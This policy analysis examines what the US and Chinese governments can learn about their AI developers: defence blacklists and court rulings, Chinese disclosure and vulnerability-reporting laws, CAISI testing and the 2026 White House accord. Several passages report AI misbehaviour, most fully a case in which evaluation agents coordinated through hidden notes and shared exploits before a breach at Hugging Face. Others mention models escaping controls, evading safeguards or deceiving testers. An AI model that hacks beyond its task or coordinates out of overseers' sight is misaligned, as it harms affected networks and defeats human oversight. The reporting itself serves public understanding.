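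Visa rules came before statements about particular AI companies. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to any institution that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, without publishing a list of the institutions. In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related bodies and had provided services to PLA research institutions. The procurement records are weak evidence of willing support, for the reason Llama illustrates. Providing services would be much stronger evidence, but the official offered no public proof.

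The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States is the most formal version of the inference. Earlier laws covered companies linked to the PLA, Chinese ministries or the defence industry. Congress created the present version in 2021 and extended it to "military-civil fusion contributors", as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) recounted in a case about the list. A company can qualify as a contributor if it knowingly receives Chinese government assistance through science and technology programmes that China's military-industrial planners started. In 2024 Congress added companies affiliated with the body that oversees China's state-owned enterprises and companies that Beijing has named a "Single Champion", a title for leading manufacturers.

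A listed company cannot contract with the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and from 2027 the Defense Department also may not buy its products through third parties. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also warns of indirect effects, including export restrictions and a greater chance of a ban on American investment.

The Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in 2025 and added Alibaba and Baidu on 8 June 2026. With these additions, Washington had accused three of China's leading AI companies of aiding the Chinese military, as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China’s military* (2026). The list then had 188 names, according to *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (Stan, 2026).

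Both companies rejected the label, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026). Alibaba says it builds its products for retail, logistics and business customers and takes no part in military-civil fusion. It also complains that, after the Pentagon briefly posted an updated list in February and withdrew it, the company spent months submitting evidence without getting a reply, according to Sputnik's *阿里巴巴起诉美国涉军黑名单获法院支持* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, also reported that the Chinese Foreign Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress foreign companies and promised unspecified measures to protect Chinese ones. Chinese analysts add that American AI developers have defence contracts too.

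### What American courts have asked for

Alibaba sued in June, arguing that the Pentagon had listed it without substantial evidence or explanation and had violated its rights to due process and free speech, according to *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist* (Dang, 2026). (Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published both Dang's and Liu's articles.) American law bars the Pentagon from hiring contractors whose lobbyists also work for a listed company. On 26 October a federal judge in California suspended that rule as it applied to Alibaba. The company had dismissed dozens of Washington lobbyists after the listing, a source told Baptista and Chen (2026), in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. Alibaba remains on the list, and the court will rule on that separately. An analyst quoted in Dow Jones Newswires' *Alibaba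 Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026) called the ruling symbolic, because Alibaba does little business in the United States.

Three rulings in August 2026 dealt with the Pentagon's evidence and procedures more directly, though none involved a developer of general-purpose AI models. On 7 August a judge in Washington temporarily blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company. The judge found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

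A week later an appeals court ruled on DJI, the world's largest drone maker. Garcia (2026) wrote in the court's opinion, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, that the Pentagon's public case rested on DJI's status as a National Enterprise Technology Center, which a Chinese planning agency awards and which brings tax breaks and cash subsidies. DJI was one of 1,636 holders, and its lawyers argued that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell also held the status. The court accepted that the status counted as government assistance. But both sides agreed that the Pentagon also had to find that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, and the Pentagon had blacked out all of that section except the heading in the public version of its report. The appeals court sent the question back to a lower court, which may read the classified version.

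On 18 August the same court ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before finalizing the listing. The Pentagon had objected that a company with advance notice could hide its ties to the Chinese state, for example by moving assets into new firms. The court answered that the Pentagon had not explained how Hesai, a publicly traded company already on the list, would do so. DJI had also made a due-process claim, but it lost only because it used a different argument, that the listing had largely shut it out of its business.

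None of these courts found that a company was free of military ties. Xiaomi, the phone maker, and AMEC, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, had earlier been removed from American military lists after suing, but their removal did not prove they had no such ties either. The rulings still make the Pentagon's list more informative, because a foreign company can now expect to see some of the case against it, and outsiders can judge whether that case concerns weapons or only subsidies.

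### Telling one company from another

American officials can reasonably treat military work by a Chinese AI company as a real possibility, but the contract data do not justify presuming it of every company. McFaul and colleagues started with military contracts and looked at who had won them. That method can show that most repeat suppliers report no state ownership, but it cannot show what share of China's AI companies supply the PLA. To measure that share, a researcher would have to start with a list of AI companies and search the records for each one.

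Even a company with no military work would struggle to benefit from a better estimate. Suppose a Chinese developer reported through the new incident channel that a customer-service model had escaped its controls, and that the model had no military use. American analysts would want to know whether the PLA had a version of it. The developer could open its sales records, but those might omit classified work, and a search of public tenders would miss contracts that the PLA awards by invitation. Beijing could vouch for the company, but it has spent two decades encouraging civilian companies to take military work, so analysts would give its assurance little weight. McFaul and colleagues note that Chinese officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public in recent years while keeping the same goals, which leaves outsiders with even less evidence.

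The blacklist can make this worse. A company that turns down PLA contracts gives up revenue and wants foreign customers and governments to notice. If Washington lists companies because of subsidies that thousands of firms could receive, a company gains nothing abroad by staying out of military work. Requiring specific evidence for each listing would restore some of the benefit of refusing.

Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish one company from another. The most direct is a contract award that names the company or its subsidiary. Joint laboratories, patents and papers shared with defence institutes also count. A shared paper may be ordinary academic work, but a command-and-control laboratory like Baidu's is much harder to dismiss. For open models, it matters whether the developer itself adapted or hosted the model for the PLA, or sent engineers to help the PLA use it. A tender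 that only names the model does not establish any of these.

Analysts also need to check who owns a supplier. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the buyers' ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. An analyst who looked only at the parent company's accounts would have missed iFlytek Digital, the largest private supplier in the CSET study.

All this evidence is better at exposing military work than at ruling it out. The best evidence for ruling it out would probably be that a company lacks the secrecy qualification required for classified military contracts in China. Some publicly traded suppliers tell investors that they hold it. A developer without it could not lawfully do such work in its own name, although an affiliate still might. A foreign government that wanted to rely on its absence would again have to trust Beijing's records of which companies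 hold it.

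## What Chinese regulators can require AI developers to hand over

The Chinese government can vouch for an AI company only as far as its officials know what the company is doing. The 2017 intelligence law lets some agencies demand help case by case. Regulators collect information routinely, mainly under rules on generative AI that seven government bodies issued in July 2023. The Cyberspace Administration (CAC) takes the lead. The issuing bodies also include the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, but not the Ministry of State Security.

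### One model through the 2023 rules

Article 2 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated by AGORA, exempts companies and research institutions that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Shanghai company that trains a large language model and uses it only to help its own engineers therefore doesn't have to file it, however capable the model is.

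Once the company turns the model into a public chatbot, Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The requirement covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which a general-purpose chatbot has. Under guidance that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, the company assesses the model by checking samples of its training data for illegal content and asking the model at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Most of these risks concern the model's output, such as calls to subvert the state, discrimination, or violations of someone's privacy. Developers also submit their lists of blocked keywords and the instructions they give data labellers.

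Once the service is live, the company must prominently display the model's name and filing number. Other companies that build applications on a filed model register with the CAC's local offices. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing and 481 applications had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. The number of separately developed models is smaller, since 109 of the 201 models registered in Beijing were fine-tuned versions of models already on the register, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*.

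Inspectors can return after launch, when Article 19 requires the company to explain on request where its training data came from, how staff labelled it and how the algorithm works. The company must also provide "necessary" technical and data assistance. The article does not mention the model's weights, the computing power used to train it, or tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking. Officials could probably demand these as necessary assistance, but they would have to know what to ask for.

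The strongest penalty in the rules themselves is suspension of the service. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that the CAC may take down unfiled services, especially popular ones. It also notes that the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, faces prosecution over pornographic content that its AI generated. Suspension is a serious threat to a consumer business but has no effect on a model with no public users.

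### What the newer rules add

The Cybersecurity Law covers the Shanghai company even while its model is in-house, because the law applies generally to operating networks in China. China's legislature first amended the law in October 2025. The changes, which took effect on 1 January 2026, raised fines and widened the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026).

The amendment also added Article 20, on AI. As translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), it commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision, but it gives developers no specific duties. The older duties on network operators matter more. Operators must report incidents that endanger cybersecurity (Article 27), cooperate with inspections (Article 51), and give technical support to the police and state security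 agencies when they are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes (Article 30).

The company would have to file a report under Article 27 if its in-house model escaped and attacked another firm's servers, but probably not if the model deceived its testers without harming any network. Fines for failing to report range from 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) in the most serious cases, such as when critical infrastructure loses its main functions. A large developer could easily afford either sum and would have more to fear from angering the officials who clear its products.

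Otherwise, regulators have added narrow rules for one kind of product at a time, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. Its examples from 2026 include rules on AI agents, companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content. The companion chatbot rules took effect on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration opened consultation on draft Interim Measures*, and Chambers reports that services above certain thresholds, such as one million registered users, need a security assessment. These rules have much the same gap as the 2023 ones, as the draft left out systems that companies use only in-house and products for overseas users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

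Rules on ethics review come closer to covering work inside the laboratory, because they apply to organisations that create AI algorithms, models and systems, whether or not the public uses them. The draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, requires each organisation to set up or hire a committee to confirm that its technology does not endanger lives or undermine the Party-led social order. China issued a final trial version in April 2026. Such a committee could notice a dangerous model long before launch, but it works for the developer, so regulators may not hear what it finds.

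The government seems to recognise the gap. In November 2026 it was preparing safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, and legislation on data, computing power and important uses of AI, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports. One aim is to guard against AI escaping human control. The reports gave no timetable.

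### Where reports of software flaws go

Chinese law restricts what officials may do with the information they collect. Inspectors under the 2023 rules must keep trade secrets confidential, and Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law lets officials use information obtained while protecting cybersecurity only for that purpose. The best public evidence on whether agencies respect these limits comes from a different kind of report, on software flaws.

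Since September 2021, companies have had to report software vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* places this duty in Article 7 of the rules, and Chambers describes it as current law in 2026. Lawyers Duan and Xie (2021) explain that the ministry has overall charge of supervising vulnerabilities, while the CAC coordinates the agencies involved. The rules cover an AI developer's apps and servers, but it is less clear whether they cover a weakness in the model itself, such as susceptibility to a prompt that defeats its safeguards.

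The ministry enforced the rules within months. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that companies around the world use to record what their software does. Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. The rules allow a company to inform a product's provider, but Alibaba Cloud had not promptly told the ministry as well, and the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months.

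In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced where the reports go next. The ministry must share them with the police and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs a vulnerability database whose partner organisations can see the reports. These partners include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hack of Anthem, an American health insurer.

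This evidence, from regulations and membership lists, shows that State Security has access to the reports, but not that its hackers have used any particular one. Other evidence makes such use likely. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and found that State Security had probably held back serious flaws from its own vulnerability database while its hackers exploited them. The ministry then wiped the database's historical data from its website. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hacking groups in China were using more flaws unknown to software makers, and called the new reporting rules a "likely" cause, although it had less than a year of data. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) concluded that State Security exploits flaws that companies and researchers submit to the government.

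Leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, suggest the police also pass on security flaws. According to Insurance Journal (2025), employees discussed asking the Ministry of Public Security for flaws that contestants had found at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking competition.

State Security also has its own suppliers. Its database had 151 member companies in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership requirements that these companies employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical, assuming every member meets its quota. Of 103 companies they identified as contributors to the industry ministry's databases, 48 also supply State Security's.

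China also has defensive reasons to collect reports of flaws. If security companies can read the reports, they can learn to detect attacks before a software maker has issued a fix. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that this would be an advantage over the American system, which relies on voluntary reports, but they could not confirm that security companies have this access. They also found signs that fewer reports were reaching software makers. CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. The database normally publishes a flaw once the maker has fixed it, so the makers may never have received many of the reports.

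The two-day rule becomes more important as AI models get better at finding flaws. Cary and Del Rosso think it also covers flaws that researchers find in other companies' code. If they are right, a Chinese developer whose model found hundreds of weaknesses in American software would have to send them all to the ministry within two days, and State Security could read them before the American companies fixed them. So American officials have reason to worry about a Chinese model's hacking ability even if they trust its developer completely.

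### Laws that keep information inside China

The rules that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the ministry also forbid them to share the details with anyone overseas except the product's provider. Several other Chinese laws also require disclosure to the state while limiting disclosure to foreigners.

| Law or rules | Duty toward the state | Limit on telling outsiders |
|---|---|---|
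| Vulnerability rules (2021) | Report flaws within two days | No details to overseas parties other than the product's provider |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Cooperate when the police or state security agencies lawfully seek data (Article 35) | No data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval (Article 36) |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | Give the police and state security agencies technical support (Article 30) | Operators of critical infrastructure keep personal and important data in China unless a transfer passes a security assessment (Article 39) |
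| Counterespionage Law (revised 2023) | Assist investigations | No unlawful supply to foreign bodies of documents or data related to national security |

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without Chinese government approval, though people often describe it as a ban on giving data to any foreign authority. The American testing body CAISI neither judges cases nor enforces laws, so a Chinese developer could argue that it may share test data with CAISI without asking. Few developers would risk this, because Chinese officials would decide whether CAISI counted as a judicial or law enforcement body, and a breach with serious consequences can bring a company a fine of up to 5 million yuan and the loss of its business licence.

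The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China revised in 2024, creates more uncertainty because it covers secrets in science and technology. A company may share information without knowing that it is secret. Xue Feng, an American geologist, bought a commercial database of Chinese oil wells for an American employer. The authorities classified the database as secret only after the sale, and in 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue to eight years in prison. An engineer with an unusual test result about a frontier model would have good reason not to share the result abroad until an official had approved it for release.

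Chinese officials can grant exceptions to most of these limits. Beijing could let American experts examine a Chinese model, much as Huawei let British engineers read its source code, and could approve sharing details of an accident through the incident channel with Washington. But a developer that wanted to prove its independence from the state would need the state's permission to share its evidence, and foreign experts would see only what Beijing had approved.

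### Limits on the state's reach

Chinese officials collect less than the law allows them to ask for. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, argue that the Chinese state steers AI companies mainly through investment, subsidies and contracts, and gives fewer direct orders than outsiders assume. They studied fifteen companies the government named AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019, including Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. By their count, the state owned an average of 6 percent of each company and had no stake in ten of them.

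A "golden share" is a stake of about 1 percent that may come with a board seat and a veto over major decisions. A fund that the CAC controls has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba, which gives the regulator a second way to get information about companies it supervises. But a director would normally learn about budgets and strategy, and might hear little about how a model behaved in testing.

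Cheng and Lim's findings on data concern information the state gives to companies. They read the contracts and found strict limits, although other researchers had suggested that Chinese AI companies improve their products with government surveillance data. When the facial-recognition company Yitu supplied a system to railway police, the contract required it to return all data and delete its own copies. Huawei's contract to run cloud services for Sichuan province included a penalty of 30 percent of the contract's value for mishandling data. Cheng and Lim do not rule out informal sharing that leaves no public record.

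These contracts protect the government's data, but not the company's. Yitu also had to hand over the source code it wrote for the police and could not keep a copy. However, the police paid for this code under a contract that Yitu could have declined, which fits Cheng and Lim's view that Chinese agencies often bargain for what they want from technology companies.

Local governments may also make it harder for Beijing to see what AI companies are doing. Cheng and Lim describe cities and provinces competing to attract these companies with subsidies and light enforcement. In 2017, for example, Shaanxi province let the retailer JD.com test delivery drones well before national regulators approved them. An official who has spent public money to attract a laboratory has little reason to send Beijing bad news about it. The state also depends on the companies for expertise, since SenseTime, iFlytek,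 Alibaba Cloud and Huawei help write national AI standards.

Some large companies have openly resisted requests for data. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba's and Tencent's finance businesses had refused to give customers' loan records to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. But in November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, and the next year Ant began sending data from its consumer credit service to the central bank. In July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws and accused it of ignoring regulators' explicit demands and evading supervision.

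Both disputes concerned commercial regulation rather than intelligence work, where a refusal would be more dangerous. They suggest a powerful company can keep information from a Chinese regulator for a year or two, until Beijing decides the matter is important enough to compel disclosure. A delay that long would matter a great deal with AI, because a model can go from training to release in months.

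### How much Beijing knows about its leading laboratories

The CAC probably knows a lot about the chatbots the Chinese public uses, because it has information on their training data, labelling rules and blocked topics, and can ask for more. Officials routinely get much less information about models before release, or about abilities unrelated to illegal content.

Voluntary promises partly cover this gap. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed the AI Industry Alliance of China's safety commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour before release and be more open about their safety work. There is no penalty for breaking the commitments, and a company can keep most of them without sending the government any test results.

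Published safety test results are rare. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the American research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model, and only nine had one by launch. Many of the models came out before the commitments, so the study does not measure whether companies have kept them. Companies may also have run tests and shared the results only with the government, or with no one, but no published rule requires developers to submit the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

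Chinese authorities are also only beginning to build their own tests. They had started work on a safety benchmark for large models by July 2026, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The initiative addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), among other concerns. Both problems matter to users, but a model could do well on both and still be able to break into a power company's network.

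Officials can also get information informally. They summon executives, sit on some boards, and have many personal connections with founders. Several technology founders, including Tencent's Pony Ma and Baidu's Robin Li, have held seats in national political bodies. Such contacts work best when officials already suspect something or a founder wants to tell them. They are less useful for finding a problem that only a few engineers understand, particularly at a young company with no state shareholder.

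Foreign governments therefore risk overestimating what Beijing knows. If a laboratory in Hangzhou lost control of an unreleased model for a few days and the model harmed no outside network, the CAC might not hear of it for weeks. American officials who had spent years warning that Chinese companies must tell the state everything would find it hard to believe that the CAC did not know.

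## American testing agreements and the September 2026 accord

American officials have tested unreleased AI models, some with their safety features removed, with the developers' agreement. No federal law requires an American company to show the government a new model, so what the government knows about a developer's work depends largely on what the developer is willing to share.

### Pledges and a short-lived reporting rule

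The present approach dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test the safety and security of their systems before public release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, describes the Trump administration's policy as a continuation of those pledges with more emphasis on cybersecurity and national security.

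Biden soon made some disclosures compulsory. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed on 30 October, drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from it. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights and the results of their own safety tests. No publicly known model had reached that threshold at the time. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Under the Act, a wilful refusal could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

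The rule covered every developer above the threshold, including any that preferred not to talk to the government. But it gave officials only information, not the right to use a model themselves, so they had to rely on tests the company had run. The Commerce Department had proposed quarterly reports but had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The same week, Trump told officials to end the other Biden-era measures regulating advanced AI (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

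### What CAISI receives

Officials kept one source of information that did not depend on Biden's order. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, then a new body in the Commerce Department, that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quoted a spokesperson in May 2026 as saying that the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

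On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, its parent institute, NIST, said the older agreements now reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, which treats AI as a race for global dominance, primarily with China. One stated purpose of the agreements is to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", so the testing serves American strategy as well as safety.

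CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its public release, and do research with the developer. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, because a tester cannot tell from a chatbot's refusal to write an attack program whether it could write one. Once the developer removes the refusals, CAISI can measure the underlying ability, which a thief with a stolen copy of the weights could also use. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can draw on secret knowledge of weapons or cyber attacks. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

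By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, so companies were giving officials access. It is less clear what officials learned, because NIST did not break the total down by company or type of test or say whether any result had delayed a release.

A developer can still withhold a lot. The announcement mentions no minimum that a developer must provide and no penalty for providing less. The word "frequently" suggests that developers submit some models with their safeguards on. A developer could also decline to submit a model used only in-house, or submit the finished model but none of the earlier versions.

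An evaluation shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble began before the model being tested was finished. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, OpenAI researchers traced the breach to early May 2026. Autonomous agents evaluating an unreleased model were struggling with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

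CAISI is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its director lasted only days in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and by November it still had no permanent head. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials said its staff were recently told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, while others hope the connection will bring it more money and attention.

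The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This affects foreign governments too, because they could compare a published evaluation with their own tests or a company's claims, but can do little with an assurance that CAISI has looked at a model and is satisfied.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

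By the summer of 2026 the administration wanted to examine the most capable models more closely. Klare attributes the change partly to evidence of AI models getting around their safeguards and partly to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review.

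The order requires officials to develop classified benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners get early access so they can fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tools.

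The 30-day limit followed an argument with industry. A rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm. Companies also got a written promise that nothing in this part of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The promise does not limit the government's powers under other laws, and later that month the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5.

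Lawyers who advise AI companies doubt that the review will stay entirely voluntary. Ropes & Gray warns that such frameworks tend to become expected practice once most of an industry joins, and that a developer may not know beforehand whether its model meets a classified threshold. Levi and colleagues find no penalty in the order for staying out, but they think a company that does so may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts, federal cybersecurity help or early access as a trusted partner.

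In contract talks in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Defense Department not use its Claude models to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred it from federal contracts, and the dispute went to court. The dispute concerned how the military could use a product, so it does not prove that a company would suffer for declining a safety test, but a developer considering whether to decline one would still remember it.

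The agencies finished the framework in August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies discussed it at the White House on 4 August and agreed to take part, but the administration kept the text private. Nolan pieced together some of the contents from reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national-security risks, without clearly defining either condition. Companies are to submit models close to launch rather than early versions. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access and limits use even by the developer's employees.

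If the last detail is right, the review restricts in-house use for up to a month, and CAISI's testing agreements are not known to do this. The review would still not cover the preceding months of development. It also appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials.

In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the standards and operating details of the White House's AI testing framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that a process known only to the largest companies would favour those companies and leave Congress to write laws without seeing it. The White House had still not released the framework the next day, according to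 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The accord's terms on audits

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general.

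The accord commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits". The company must first monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, and ensure they do not hack other systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the hacking clause to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed. An internal team then checks that these controls work.

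The third layer is an outside audit. According to webindia123's account of the text, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company must partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", which assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

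These terms leave most of the important choices to the company, which picks the auditor and can decide how much to show them. An auditor might satisfy the wording by interviewing staff and reading policies, but would learn far more by testing a model without its safeguards. Under the reported terms, the auditor's findings go to the board, and no one has to publish them or send them to the government, so the accord could make a company safer without Washington learning anything new.

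The accord's signatories also differ from the companies that have testing agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has a testing agreement but is not among the six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies with announced testing agreements. An official describing how American developers work with the government would have to go through them one by one.

A company that breaks the accord faces no stated penalty. The White House announced no way to enforce it, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. Duball points out that Trump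 did not name the Federal Trade Commission. That agency usually acts when a company deceives consumers, which might include claiming an audit that never took place.

The signatories allowed for stronger rules later. "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," they wrote. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as a start rather than the only thing the companies would do.

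The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It must have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. By the same day it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, according to the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

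The dates at least make some failures visible, since reporters can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the commitments remain voluntary and that no deadline requires an auditor to finish its work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before any outsider had examined a model.

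### A request to stop research

The administration had meanwhile made a harder request of some of the same companies, asking them to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on this work, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked for the pause partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It was unclear whether all the companies agreed to pause. The New York Times also reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause.

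On 2 December the NSA publicly advised organisations to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rest on different mathematics. Three days later the two companies responded in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They confirmed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", and they announced no pause.

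The companies defended the research as a way to learn what a model can do before its release and to give defenders time to act. They also pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", which suggests they might resist a pause because it would not stop Chinese labs. But *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they restricted access to the research, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

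Consent worked well for learning about the problem. Officials heard of a serious discovery months before the public did, from companies that no federal law required to report it. Whether consent worked for stopping the research is less clear. The statement neither announced a pause nor said that the companies had refused one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the work continued at full speed or in a smaller group, or stopped for a while. If Beijing asked Washington to confirm that the research had stopped, American officials could pass on the companies' word. But Chinese officials would know that the companies had consulted the government about what to disclose, and might wonder what the two had agreed to leave out.

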